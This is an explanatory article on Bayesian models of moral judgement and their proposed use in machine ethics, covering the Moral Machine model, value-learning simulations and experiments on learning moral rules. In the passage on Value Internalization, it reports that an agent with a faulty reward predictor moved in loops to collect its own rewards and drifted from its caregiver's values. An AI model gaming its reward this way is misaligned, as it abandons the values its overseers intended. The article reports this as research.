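# Bayesian models of commonsense moral judgement and their use in machine ethics

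## Moral judgement, norms and Bayesian inference

Commonsense moral judgement is the everyday judgement, made without training in ethics, that an act is right, wrong or permissible. Children acquire it without anyone listing the principles behind it. They watch a few adults make a few choices, often inconsistent ones, and learn to judge new people and situations. Some cognitive scientists explain this as Bayesian inference, in which a person treats other people's choices as evidence of what those people value and weighs that evidence by the rules of probability. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) expressed this idea mathematically in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, and others soon adapted it for machine ethics.

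*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) applied Bayesian inference to dilemmas from an online survey, the Moral Machine. In one of them, the brakes of a self-driving car fail. If the car stays on course, it kills three elderly people crossing against the signal. If it swerves, its three passengers, a child and two adults, die. Even if a model could perfectly predict what most people would say the car should do, that would not settle whether the car, or any other machine, should act on the prediction, because those people might share a prejudice.

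What the car should do is a question for machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral behaviour into machines rather than guide the people who use them. Some designers aim only to prevent harmful actions. A more ambitious aim is to build what the philosopher James Moor calls "explicit ethical agents" in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, published in Philosophy Now. These robots can work out a reasonable resolution when ethical principles conflict, and we can think of them as acting from ethics, not merely according to it. A model of human moral judgement might serve either aim, by checking an action the machine has already planned or by resolving the conflict between principles.

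### From values to choices

The models begin with utility, a number that represents how good an outcome is to the person choosing. In the 2017 learning model, utility covers welfare of any kind, not just pleasure or money, and a person's utility can include other people's welfare. For the car, Kim and colleagues calculate utility by multiplying each feature of the survivors by a weight, which measures how much a person cares about that feature, and adding up the results.

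Suppose Anna assigns 1 to every life saved, adds 0.5 if the life is a child's, and subtracts 0.3 if the person was crossing against the signal (the numbers are invented). Staying on course saves the passengers, which is worth 3.5 to her. Swerving saves the pedestrians, which is worth 3 − 0.9 = 2.1.

If Anna always took the better option she would stay on course every time. Real people waver, misread the picture or change their minds, so the models use a softmax choice rule, which turns utilities into probabilities:

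P(a) = exp(β·U(a)) / Σ exp(β·U(a′))

Here exp is the exponential function, U(a) is the utility of option a, and the sum runs over all the options a′. If an action's outcome is uncertain, U(a) is its expected utility, which is the sum of the possible outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. The number β sets how closely choices follow utility. With two options, the choice probabilities depend only on β and the difference in utility between the options. For Anna this difference is 1.4, so with β = 1 she swerves with probability 1/(1 + exp(1.4)), or about 0.20. The probability is 0.5 at β = 0 and less than 0.001 at β = 5.

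Besides adding realism, the noise prevents one out-of-character act from permanently ruling out a hypothesis about Anna. It also makes choice frequencies informative, because someone who chooses two options almost equally often probably sees little difference between them.

### From choices back to values

An observer sees what Anna chooses and has to work back to her weights. Bayes' rule does this:

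P(h | d) = P(d | h)·P(h) / Σ P(d | h′)·P(h′)

P(h) is the prior, the probability of a hypothesis before the data. P(d | h) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. P(h | d) is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after the data. The sum covers all the hypotheses under consideration and makes the posteriors add up to 1. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that because prior and likelihood multiply, a very small value of either needs a very large value of the other to offset it.

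An observer considers two hypotheses about Anna. Either she has the weights above, or she counts every life equally and ignores both age and signals. She would stay on course with probability 0.80 under the first hypothesis and 0.50 under the second, where the options tie at 3. If the observer starts at even odds and sees Anna stay on course, the probability of the unequal weights rises to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.25), or 0.62. After five such choices in a row, it is 0.91. For an observer who starts with a prior of 0.10, the probability is 0.15 after one choice and 0.54 after five. Both observers reason correctly from the same evidence, but they reach different conclusions because their priors differ.

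More data of the same kind will bring these two observers closer together, but it cannot show why Anna stays on course. She may be doing so for the sake of the child, because of the signal, or because she dislikes making the car intervene at all. If these hypotheses give her choices the same probability, observing more of those choices does not change their relative odds. To distinguish between them, the observer needs a different dilemma, such as one in which nobody crosses against the signal.

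### One person and the group

A hierarchical Bayesian model takes its prior for one person's weights from other people. It assumes that each person's weights come from a distribution that belongs to the person's group, and the observer infers the individual weights and the group's distribution together. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both use a normal distribution centred on the group's average weights. Lee (2011), in *How cognitive modeling can benefit from hierarchical Bayesian models*, sees a theoretical benefit in this as well as a statistical one, because the modeller has to say both how people's parameters produce their behaviour and how those parameters come to differ from person to person.

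The practical effect is partial pooling, the pull of an individual's estimate towards the group average. Suppose the group's mean weight on some feature is 0.5, with a variance of 0.04 between members. One member's own answers suggest a weight of 1.5, but there are few of them, so that figure has a variance of 0.16. Cook (2026), in *Posterior mean*, gives the formula for normal distributions: the combined estimate is an average of the two figures, each counted in proportion to its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. The group's precision is 25 and the individual's is 6.25, so the estimate is

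(25 × 0.5 + 6.25 × 1.5) / (25 + 6.25) = 0.70.

The person's answers averaged 1.5, but the model's estimate is much closer to the group average. If the person answers more sets of questions of the same size, and each set again averages 1.5, the variance of the person's own average falls in inverse proportion to the number of sets, and the model's estimate rises toward 1.5.

| Sets of answers | Variance of the person's own figure | Share given to the person's own data | Combined estimate |
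|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 20% | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 33% | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 80% | 1.30 |
| 100 | 0.0016 | 96% | 1.46 |

The pull also depends on how much the group's members differ. If the variance between them had been 0.16 instead of 0.04, a single set of answers would already have moved the estimate to 1.00.

The two cruder alternatives to partial pooling are complete pooling, which gives everyone the group average, and no pooling, which estimates each person separately. The textbook Bayes Rules!, in its chapter *(Normal) Hierarchical Models without Predictors*, compares all three on the popularity of songs, scored from 0 to 100, where the overall average is about 58. The artist Lil Skies averages 79.3 on three songs and Camila Cabello 77.1 on 38. Partial pooling lowers the estimate for Lil Skies more than the one for Cabello, because three hits may be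 luck. It also predicts a wide range around the average for an artist with no songs in the data, whereas the no-pooling model cannot make a prediction for that artist.

Partial pooling reduces the error in estimated moral weights across a group when there is little data on each member. But it makes a member who holds an unusual view, and has had little chance to express it, look conventional. If the 1.5 in the example is that person's true weight, then the estimate of 0.70 is wrong, and a machine that used it to act on that person's behalf would be acting on the majority's values.

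### Weights, group norms and rules

Modellers use these tools to infer three different things, and everyday talk of "norms" tends to blur them.

Both Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues and Kim and colleagues use "group norm" to mean the average of the weights that a group's members place on each feature. A norm in this sense does not forbid anything, and it may not match any member's weights. If half the group puts a weight of 0 on a feature and the other half puts 1, the norm is 0.5, which no member holds. The models therefore estimate the spread of weights within a group as well as the average.

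A rule is an explicit prohibition or obligation that applies to the act itself. *Learning a commonsense moral theory* sketches a way to add rules to a utility by subtracting δ·D(a) from the welfare an outcome brings, where D(a) measures how far the act breaks the rule and δ measures how much the person cares about that. Someone whose utility contains only weights on people's welfare will swerve once the pedestrians outnumber the passengers by enough. Someone who also holds that one must never make a deliberate move that kills will want a larger margin. Enough welfare can therefore outweigh a rule, unless the modeller sets δ so high that no realistic margin is enough. To look for a rule in the data, a modeller can keep the act the same and raise the stakes, and choices that hardly change would suggest that the person holds one.

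*Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) goes further and treats a rule as a shared cause of behaviour that acts alongside each person's desires. (The paper calls this a social norm, though it is a rule in the sense just given.) Its example is a passer-by who picks up litter. Observers tend to attribute this to an obligation to keep the streets clean, since few people enjoy handling rubbish. In the paper's model, observers use Bayes' rule to infer the desire and the obligation together. A model without rules could explain the behaviour only by an unusually strong desire to handle litter or to have clean pavements.

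### Bayesian minds and Bayesian statistics

"Bayesian" can describe the mind being studied or only the statistics used to study it. Lee calls the theory about minds "Bayes in the head", and notes that researchers can fit a psychological model to data by Bayesian methods whatever the model assumes about how people think. The psychologist John Kruschke distinguishes the two uses by where the data come from and what the parameters refer to, in *Bayesian models of mind, psychometric models, and data analytic models* (2011), on the blog Doing Bayesian Data Analysis. In a Bayesian model of vision, the data are the light that falls on the retina, and the parameters are the shape and lighting that the viewer's mind tries to infer.

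The 2017 learning model is of this kind. Its learner might be a child, its data are the acts the child sees, and its parameters are the weights the child attributes to other people. In Kim and colleagues' survey model, the data are the respondents' answers. The respondents don't infer anything about anyone, but add up their own weights and choose, with some noise. Researchers then use Bayesian inference to estimate those weights, and Kim and colleagues hope an artificial agent can do the same.

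If the survey model predicts answers well, that is evidence that people's choices depend on the listed features in a roughly additive way, and that members of a group resemble one another. It is not evidence that people use Bayes' rule, because people who had learned how to weigh those features purely by imitation would give the same answers. To test whether people use Bayes' rule, experimenters have to vary the evidence people see and check whether their judgements shift as the rule predicts.

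Bowers and Davis (2012) object that a Bayesian model's success is weak support for its particular priors and likelihoods, because another set would quite likely fit as well. Griffiths and colleagues (2012) reply that a Bayesian model is an empirical hypothesis like any other, to be judged by its new predictions. The objection is strongest when a modeller chooses the prior after seeing the results, and much weaker when the prior has an independent source. For example, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes research that measured how everyday quantities, such as film takings, are actually distributed and compared those distributions with people's predictions. Nobody has a comparable record of how much people truly care about their kin, so the objection applies more strongly to models of moral judgement than to models of those everyday predictions.

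An older worry comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who showed in 1972 that people often neglect base rates, or priors, when they estimate probabilities. Defenders of Bayesian models mostly answer that the models describe the problem a mind has to solve and its ideal solution, without specifying the mental steps. A designer who only wants to forecast people's answers can ignore this dispute, since the statistics work whether or not people reason this way. But the claim that a machine would acquire its values as a child does also depends on the psychology being right.

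### The appeal in 2017 and 2018

Kim and colleagues contrasted their approach with deep learning, the training of large neural networks, which by then had done well at vision and translation. Such networks often needed millions of hand-labelled examples, whereas a respondent in a typical Moral Machine session judges thirteen dilemmas. Humans can learn from few and noisy examples, and the hierarchical model tried to do the same by using the group's judgements to supplement each individual's. Critics also called neural networks black boxes, and Kim and colleagues pointed to a European law, due to take effect in 2018, which they read as a ban on automated decisions with an adverse legal effect on the people concerned. A regulator or a passenger can read the hierarchical model's table of weights.

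Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues proposed a related compromise, in which a machine is given a broad set of abstract principles and learns their weights from the people around it. They reasoned that a machine that had to learn separately how much each person matters to each other person would learn slowly and have no basis for judging cases involving strangers, while one with too rigid a theory would miss the variety of what people value.

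Large language models have since weakened the argument that Bayesian models are useful because data are scarce. They can generate answers to moral questions in ordinary language without anyone first collecting new labelled dilemmas or listing features. They have done less to weaken the argument that Bayesian models are easy to interpret, but that argument was always weaker than it seemed. A weight on "elderly" is easy to read, but it shows how much age itself matters only if the modeller's list includes every feature that tends to go along with age.

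## Simulations of how a learner acquires moral values

The 2017 learning model also depends on a list that its designers chose, but this list contains relationships between people, not features such as age. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues proposed formulas for how people weigh one another's welfare, how an observer infers these weights from behaviour, and how the observer then settles on their own values. To see what the formulas imply, they simulated a small society, first with one generation of learners and then with many.

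### How one person counts another's welfare

A completely selfish person in the model has a utility equal to their own welfare, R. Someone with what the paper calls a level-1 moral theory counts other people's welfare too:

U(i) = (1 − γ)·R(i) + γ·Σ α(i,j)·R(j)

Here i is the person choosing, and the sum runs over everyone else. The number γ sets how much i cares about others as opposed to themselves, and α(i,j) is how much i values person j. The paper calls these utilities recursive because one person's utility contains other people's. The simulations use only level 1, but the nesting can go deeper. At level 2, i counts j's level-1 utility, and so cares indirectly about the people j cares about.

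A society of 20 people has 380 values of α. The model derives them all from six principles, each a relationship that either holds between two people or does not. The principles are self, kin, in-group (any shared affiliation that a culture treats as morally relevant, such as religion or nationality), all people, direct reciprocity and indirect reciprocity. Direct reciprocity links particular friends or neighbours who cooperate, and does not necessarily extend to friends of friends. Indirect reciprocity links everyone in a wider circle of cooperators, such as the employees of one organisation.

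Each person puts a weight on each principle. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and γ is 1 minus the weight on self. To find how much i values j, the model adds up the weights of the principles that apply to the pair:

α(i,j) = φ(i,j) + Σ w(p)·f(p,i,j)

Here w(p) is i's weight on principle p, and f(p,i,j) is 1 if that relationship holds between i and j and 0 otherwise. The term φ(i,j) stands for feelings about j that no principle explains, such as love or hatred.

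Suppose Ben's weights are 0.2 on self, 0.4 on kin, 0.3 on in-group and 0.1 on all people, with no weight on reciprocity and no special feelings for anyone. He can give up 4 units of his own welfare to give someone else 10, or do nothing, which has a utility of 0. If the recipient is an out-group stranger, only the weight on all people applies, so α is 0.1 and helping has a utility of 0.2 × (−4) + 0.8 × 0.1 × 10 = 0. If the recipient is a relative in his own group, α is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.8, and the utility of helping is −0.8 + 6.4 = 5.6. The softmax choice rule turns these utilities into probabilities.

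| Recipient | α | Utility of paying | Probability that Ben pays (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-group stranger | 0.1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| In-group stranger | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.92 |
| Relative in another group | 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.96 |
| Relative in the same group | 0.8 | 5.6 | 0.996 |

The same weights determine Ben's choices in cases he has never faced. For example, he would be indifferent between giving 10 to the relative in his group and giving 80 to the out-group stranger.

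An observer learns more from some of Ben's choices than from others. Almost any plausible weight on kin would lead him to help his relative, so seeing him do it tells an observer little. His choice about the stranger is finely balanced. At β = 5, the value used in the simulations, he would help 40% of the time if the stranger gained 9 and 69% of the time if the stranger gained 12. Choices near this balance point let an observer estimate his weight on all people more precisely.

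### Inferring weights and hidden relationships

The learner in the model sees choices like Ben's and infers the weights behind them with Bayes' rule. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues assume that the learner knows who is related to whom and who belongs to which group, but cannot observe who has a reciprocal relationship. This makes behaviour ambiguous, because a person who helps a few members of another group may have little bias towards their own, or a strong bias and a few friends outside it. They give the excuse "Some of my best friends are black" as an example.

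The learner therefore infers the hidden relationships along with the weights:

P(W | choices) ∝ Σ P(choices | W, D, C)·P(W)·P(D)·P(C)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". W stands for the weights, D for a pattern of direct reciprocity and C for the membership of the cooperative circle. The sum runs over every possible D and C. Under the prior P(D), each additional friendship makes a pattern less probable by a constant factor, which depends on a parameter λ. Under the prior P(C), each person has a probability π of belonging to the circle. The simulations set λ to 1 and π to 0.5, so before seeing anything the learner gives any two people a 25% chance of both belonging. Twenty people form 190 pairs, which allow more than 10⁵⁷ patterns of friendship. The program samples from these instead of listing them, alternating between sampling and improving its estimates of the weights.

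The model represents groups through P(W), the hierarchical prior centred on each group's norm. These simulations give both groups the same fixed spread of weights instead of estimating it, so a learner cannot discover that one group is more divided than the other.

In the simulated society, each of the 20 people has one relative and belongs to one of two groups of equal size. A learner watches 500, 1,000 or 2,000 choices. In some, a person decides whether to give up welfare so that someone else gains more. In others, the person loses nothing and decides which of two people receives a benefit. The program draws new amounts each time, so no two choices are alike.

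Like a child, the learner mostly sees choices made by kin and other in-group members. It soon infers their weights accurately but stays very uncertain about the out-group's. It also identifies the cooperative circle quickly, since every choice by a member gives some information about the whole circle. The learner takes longer to learn direct reciprocity and makes more errors, because friendships are rare and each involves only two people.

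The simulated data contain little noise, although the paper describes moral learning as a problem of sparse and noisy data. The amounts at stake are typically around 10, and at β = 5 a person picks an option that is better by one unit of utility more than 99% of the time. The learner also has the correct formulas and list of principles. The simulation therefore shows that someone who already understands how people make moral choices could recover their weights from a few hundred examples. It does not show whether children have that understanding, and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues leave open whether sensitivity to the principles is innate or learned.

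### Copying the people one values

A child may know perfectly well what the neighbours value and want no part of it. The model therefore needs an account of how learners choose their own weights, and it gives them preferences about which values to hold, which the paper calls meta-values. One of these is external alignment, in which a learner L picks the weights that maximise

U_external(w) = − Σ α(L,i)·Σ (w(p) − w_i(p))²

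The outer sum runs over the other people i and the inner sum over the principles p. This utility falls when the learner's weights differ from person i's, and it falls further the more the learner values i. The best weights are therefore an average of other people's weights, each counted in proportion to α.

Whom the learner values depends in turn on the weights the learner has adopted, so each round of learning affects the next. For example, a child might at first value only a caregiver, Ben, with an attachment of φ = 1, and copy Ben's weights exactly. These include a weight on the in-group, so the child now values the eight other members of the group at 0.4 each and ten outsiders at 0.1 each. Ben counts for 1.8 out of a total of 6, with 1 from attachment and 0.8 from being a relative in the same group. His share of the next average is therefore only 30%, whereas with φ = 10 it would have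 been 72%.

In simulations, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues gave each of 20 learners a different caregiver. Learners with weak attachments ended up near their group's average, while those with strong attachments kept their caregiver's weights. The researchers then added a moral exemplar, a saint-like figure with high weights on indirect reciprocity and all people. Learners with a moderate attachment to the exemplar mixed the exemplar's values with their caregiver's, and those with a strong attachment mostly adopted the exemplar's. The same mechanism would let a demagogue narrow people's values.

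These learners infer their caregivers' weights almost perfectly, so the simulations don't test what happens when a child misreads a parent. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) studies that problem with a different kind of learner. A simulated caregiver rewards an agent for reaching a green square on a small grid, then leaves after 6,000 episodes. An ordinary agent, which learns from rewards by trial and error, soon stops going to the square. An agent that has learned to predict the caregiver's rewards, and rewards itself accordingly, keeps reaching the square as well as before. But with a predictor trained on a twelfth of the data, the agent collected more and more of its own rewards while reaching the square less often, because it had learned to move in loops that the faulty predictor scored highly. A learner that poorly understands its caregiver's values can therefore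 drift away from them once the caregiver is no longer there to correct it.

External alignment is also limited even without errors, because averaging other people's values cannot make a learner more impartial than the most impartial of those people. Copying can explain how an unusual view spreads through a society, but not how the view first arose.

### Loving a saint and loving a sinner

To explain new values, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues add internal alignment, in which learners change their weights until the weights fit their feelings for particular people. Their examples include Huckleberry Finn, who grows up accepting slavery but becomes attached to Jim, a runaway slave, and a homophobic father who discovers that his own child is gay. The learner maximises

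U_internal(w) = − Σ (α(L,i) − Σ w(p)·f(p,L,i))²

For each person i, the formula compares how much the learner values i, feelings included, with how much the learner should value i according to their principles alone.

Suppose Ben knows one relative and eight other people in his group, and ten outsiders. He comes to love one of the outsiders, Carla, with φ = 1, so he now values her at 1.1, although his principles imply a value of only 0.1. Raising his weight on all people to 1.1 would close this gap but open nine others, because he has no special feelings for the remaining outsiders. The best compromise is to set that weight to the average of his valuations of the ten outsiders, (9 × 0.1 + 1.1)/10 = 0.2, which doubles the value his principles imply for every outsider. His weight on the in-group falls from 0.3 to 0.2, so his valuation of its members stays the same.

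If Ben repeats the calculation from his new weights, the gap for Carla is still 1, because his love adds to whatever his principles imply. His weight on all people rises to 0.3 and then to 0.4, when his weight on the in-group reaches zero. Under this formula, only the limits on the weights stop the drift. External alignment can hold it back, because Ben also wants to agree with the people he values.

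The paper summarizes the difference between its two mechanisms as loving a saint versus loving a sinner. Someone who loves a saint can copy the saint's impartial weights, which is external alignment. A sinner has no weights worth copying, so the learner has to find a principle that covers the sinner. In the simulations, a sinner is an outsider who is not in the cooperative circle either, so the only principle left is "all people". Loving a sinner can therefore broaden a learner's values more than loving a saint. Among parochial people, who put most of their weight on kin and in-group, a learner attached to a cooperative outsider gave more weight to indirect reciprocity, while a learner attached to a sinner gave more weight to everyone.

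Hatred has the opposite effect. If Ben had come to hate Carla as strongly as he loved her (φ = −1), his weight on all people would have fallen from 0.1 to 0. In the paper's simulations, when a learner surrounded by impartial people came to hate an in-group member, the learner's concern narrowed to kin and direct reciprocity. A learner who came to hate a cooperative outsider shifted weight from all people to the in-group.

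Real people don't always resolve such an inconsistency by changing their weights. The father might decide that his child is not like other gay people, or his love might weaken. He might also never notice a conflict, or live with it. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues mention all of these possibilities, but their simulated learners can only change their weights.

### Change over generations

The researchers then let each generation of learners become the models for the next. The society began with parochial values. In each generation, one, three or five of its 20 members formed a new attachment to someone other than their caregiver. In one set of runs, the program picked that person at random, so about half of the attachments were to someone in another group. In another set, it picked people in proportion to how often the learner interacted with them, so few attachments were between groups.

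| New attachments per generation | To people at random | In proportion to contact |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Very little lasting change | Almost no change |
| 15% | Complete shift to impartial values, after many generations | Slower than with random attachments |
| 25% | Impartial values dominate after three generations | Impartial values overtake parochial ones after about ten generations |

With internal alignment switched off, the society's values hardly changed, no matter how many attachments people formed. This follows from the limit on copying, because these runs contained no saints.

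Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues conclude that moral learning can pass on a group's biases. In both sets of runs in the table, the learners mostly observed their own kin and group, and the difference between the columns comes from whom they became attached to. Observing more of the out-group would not by itself have made them impartial, because its members were just as parochial. Limited contact seems to preserve parochial values in this simulated society by limiting the attachments to outsiders that would weaken them. The simulations do not separately vary how skewed the learners' observations are, so they cannot measure the effect of that skew.

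A moral exemplar changed values within a single generation, and the change was larger when the exemplar influenced 75% of people rather than 25%. The change lasted but did not grow, and according to the paper it may eventually disappear. Values kept shifting only if the exemplar continued to influence later generations, like a saint whose good deeds people retell.

The researchers also simulated the reverse case, starting with an impartial society whose members formed attachments mostly within their own group. Its values did not become parochial. The paper calls this a "moral ratchet" because concern widens more easily than it narrows. Under the formula for internal alignment, an impartial person who grows fond of an in-group member gains nothing by moving weight from the principle of valuing all people to that of valuing the in-group. Both principles already apply to the friend, so the change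 would only make the person undervalue every outsider.

But the researchers tested the ratchet only with affection. They simulated hatred in single learners but not over generations. In the calculation for Ben, hatred lowers the weight on all people by exactly as much as love raises it, so a society in which people regularly came to hate outsiders could lose its impartial values. The model also doesn't explain why people form attachments. The researchers chose how many would form and made all of them positive in the runs over generations. The simulated society's moral progress is partly a result of those choices.

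### What the model leaves out

None of these simulations uses human data. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call the specific mathematical forms "provisional commitments" and say their implementation is unlikely to be fully correct. They defend the general ideas of recursive utility, hierarchical inference and alignment, and say that details such as the normal distribution or the squared differences do not affect the main results. The numbers of generations are therefore best read as comparisons between conditions, since simulated generations have not been matched to historical ones.

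They list several things the model lacks, including rules such as "do not lie", which the appendix sketches and others have studied in experiments. They also note that people may refuse to trade some values against others. The model measures all welfare on a single scale, so a large enough benefit can always compensate for a harm, whereas people sometimes act as if no amount of money could make up for a life. The model also doesn't represent what someone deserves, so it cannot capture rewards for effort or punishments that fit a crime. Its two groups are the same size and hold similar values, which leaves open whether a minority's values would survive or be absorbed into the majority's.

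The most serious gap may be context. A parent may favour their own child at home but, as the paper points out, must treat all the children equally when chaperoning a school trip. A fixed weight on kin cannot capture this. Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) found in *How social relationships shape moral wrongness judgments* that Americans expect different relationships to serve different functions. They asked 423 people how much care, hierarchy, reciprocity and mating they expected in relationships such as those between siblings, housemates or romantic partners. These expectations precisely predicted how wrong 1,320 other people judged particular actions to be within each relationship. What siblings owe each other thus differs in kind from what housemates owe each other, and a single number for how much one person values another cannot represent that difference.

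### Tests with people

Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, later tested one part of the model, the inference of other people's weights. In their experiment, 83 people watched four computer-controlled characters choose between pairs of payoffs and predicted each character's next choice. Each character had fixed weights on its own payoff and on the other player's. The researchers scored models by how improbable the participants' predictions were under each one, so lower scores are better. A Bayesian model that updated continuous weights after every choice scored 5,811. The same model without learning scored 10,684, and one that used only the most recent choice scored 12,058. The best of more than 15,000 models that sorted characters into a few types, such as selfish or competitive, scored about 8,470.

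This is good evidence that people place others on a graded scale of selfishness and altruism and revise that placement as they watch. It is weaker evidence that they use Bayes' rule, since, as Stanley and colleagues acknowledge, other ways of combining memory with new evidence might explain the results equally well. All the characters were strangers, so the experiment did not test whether people infer how much weight someone gives to kin, or whether they pool what they know about a group. In a second experiment, 73 students played against one another, and most gave their own payoff roughly nine times the weight of a stranger's. Ben's ratio is 2.5 to 1, so he is probably a good deal kinder to strangers than most students are, although the ratios are not strictly comparable because the students' utilities also included reactions to inequality.

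Magid and Schulz (2017) ran the closest test of external alignment. They asked 214 adults how strongly they endorsed statements on subjects from neatness to fairness, and how strongly another person would. That person was a loved one for some participants and an acquaintance for others. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how wrong most people would think it is to neglect such things. On subjects the other person cared about more than the participant did, ratings averaged 61.0 in the loved-one group and 57.4 in the acquaintance group. The groups did not differ reliably on the remaining subjects.

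So love does seem to make another person's values matter morally, though the effect is small. Magid and Schulz think people keep their own opinion of neatness, rather than copying a loved one's, and come to believe that ignoring the loved one's opinion could hurt that person. External alignment requires people's own weights to change, which the experiment did not measure.

Internal alignment makes a stronger prediction, that affection for one outsider spreads to the rest. Research on contact between groups supports this less strongly than it once seemed to. *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp* cites a 2006 meta-analysis in which contact usually improved attitudes towards the entire out-group, and even towards groups that took no part. To avoid publication bias, Lowe (2025), in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, combined 41 experiments with preregistered main outcomes. The average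 effect was about a tenth of a standard deviation, and contact changed attitudes and behaviour more towards the people met than towards their group as a whole.

A gap of this kind is consistent with the model, in which Ben values Carla at 1.2 and the other outsiders at only 0.2 after one round of internal alignment. Contact in an experiment also may not create anything as strong as love. But the same gap would appear if people treated the outsiders they like as exceptions. Lowe's results are stronger evidence against the fast change in the simulations, where a few attachments per generation transform a society. Change that fast requires affection for individuals to keep spreading to their groups, and in the experiments it spread only weakly.

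Research on children raises a different difficulty for the model, whose learner starts with an attachment to a caregiver and comes to value others from there. *When development constricts our moral circle* (Marshall, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which children aged five to ten in five countries heard about a child who was hungry or had fallen, and judged whether a bystander had to help. In every country, the younger children thought that parents, friends and strangers all had to. Older children in Germany and the United States thought that only parents did. In India and Japan, older children generally shared the broader view, and in Uganda they held it more strongly than the younger children did.

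External alignment could produce these differences if children begin with a large weight on all people and then move towards the weights of the adults around them. The narrow starting point fits the evidence badly. But the evidence is also incomplete, because the weights describe choices between one person's welfare and another's, and a child who says that strangers must help has not had to choose between a stranger and a brother. Marshall and colleagues also note that when children have to give up something of their own, such as stickers, older children give more to strangers than younger ones do.

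## Experiments on how people learn moral rules

The simulated learner of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues infers how much people care about one another, but it doesn't learn moral rules. Children learn many such rules from very little evidence. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir note in *Rational learners and parochial norms* (2023) that parents rarely give young children explicit moral instruction, and when they do, they mostly say "no!" or "don't!".

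A child who hears "don't!" after breaking a promise could conclude that people must keep their own promises. The same evidence fits a broader rule, that everyone should minimize broken promises, including those made by other people. Most people settle on the narrower rule. They also distinguish causing harm from allowing it, and intended harm from harm that is a side effect, although hardly any parents explain either distinction.

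The legal scholar John Mikhail attributes this to an innate moral grammar, on the model of Noam Chomsky's theory of language. Children master rules of grammar that the sentences they hear seem too few to teach, which suggests that they are born with part of the structure. Mikhail argues that the same is true of morality. The strongest support for his view is the range of what people know, which includes a duty to rescue, a ban on unreasonable risks, and excuses such as an honest mistake. To apply any of these, a person has to compare what someone did with what they could have done instead. A child also needs the concepts of intention and cause before any example can be evidence about these rules. A theory of learning that explains only one moral distinction is therefore a weak alternative to Mikhail's.

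The philosopher Shaun Nichols thinks that children can learn more from the evidence than this argument allows. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, propose that children use a principle of statistical inference that also helps them learn words. Children learn what "dog" means without being told what isn't a dog, because if the word had a broader meaning, they would have heard it used for other things too. Similarly, if a rule covered allowing something to happen as well as doing it, someone should have scolded the child for allowing it. According to May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, Nichols supports this with a corpus of recorded conversations, which suggests that adults often tell children only what the children themselves should or shouldn't do. On this theory, children need no special moral faculty to learn the rules. The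 theory also makes the testable prediction that people who see different examples will learn rules of different scope.

### The size principle

Suppose that a narrow rule covers 4 kinds of case, all of them things a person might do. A wide rule covers the same 4 and another 4 that consist in allowing something. An adult picks examples at random from the cases the rule covers. The chance of picking any particular case is 1/4 under the narrow rule and 1/8 under the wide one. If a child hears about three violations, and all three are things that somebody did, the likelihoods are

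narrow rule: (1/4)³ = 1/64

wide rule: (1/8)³ = 1/512

The evidence favours the narrow rule by 8 to 1, so with equal priors its posterior probability is 8/9, or 0.89. It was 0.67 after the first example and would be 0.97 after five. This follows from the size principle, which says that among hypotheses that fit randomly drawn examples, the narrower one gains probability with each example. A single violation that involved allowing something instead of doing it would reduce the narrow rule's probability to zero.

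*When in Rome, do as Bayesians do* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2020) illustrates the principle with eight rolls of a die: 1, 1, 3, 2, 1, 2, 4 and 1. A ten-sided die could produce these numbers, but a four-sided die is (10/4)⁸, or about 1,500, times as likely to do so.

Parents' examples may not be random in the way that rolls of a die are. If parents comment only on what the child does, whatever the rule's scope, then three scoldings for doing something are just as likely under the wide rule as under the narrow one, and the probability stays at 0.50 however many more follow. In an intermediate case, parents following the wide rule might still devote nine comments in ten to the child's own acts, because those are what they notice. The three examples then favour the narrow rule by only (1/0.9)³, or 1.4 to 1, and its probability rises to 0.58. The corpus therefore supports Nichols's theory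 less than it first seems to. It suggests that parents seldom mention allowing, but the theory also requires that they would mention it if their rules covered it.

### Expecting rules to be about acts

Nichols and colleagues found that after seeing a single violation, in which someone intentionally caused an outcome, participants inferred that the rule was act-based, meaning that it prohibits producing the outcome but not allowing it. The size principle can't easily explain such a quick inference, since one example favours the narrow rule by only 2 to 1 in the calculation above. People seem to expect act-based rules before they see any evidence.

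Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest that people's expectation that a new rule will be act-based is learned from other rules rather than innate. Most of the rules people meet are act-based, so they form an overhypothesis, a belief about what rules are usually like, and use it as the prior for the next rule. A hierarchical Bayesian model of people's weights has the same structure, but it generalises across people instead of rules.

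Ayars and Nichols tested the idea by varying which rules participants learned before they judged a new one. In one study, participants learned either three act-based rules or three consequence-based ones, which also prohibited allowing the outcome. Those who learned the consequence-based rules were more likely to think that a new rule prohibited allowing an outcome. In another study, three consequence-based rules had more effect than one. In the last study, participants who saw laws that applied even to accidents were more likely than the others to think that a new rule also covered accidents.

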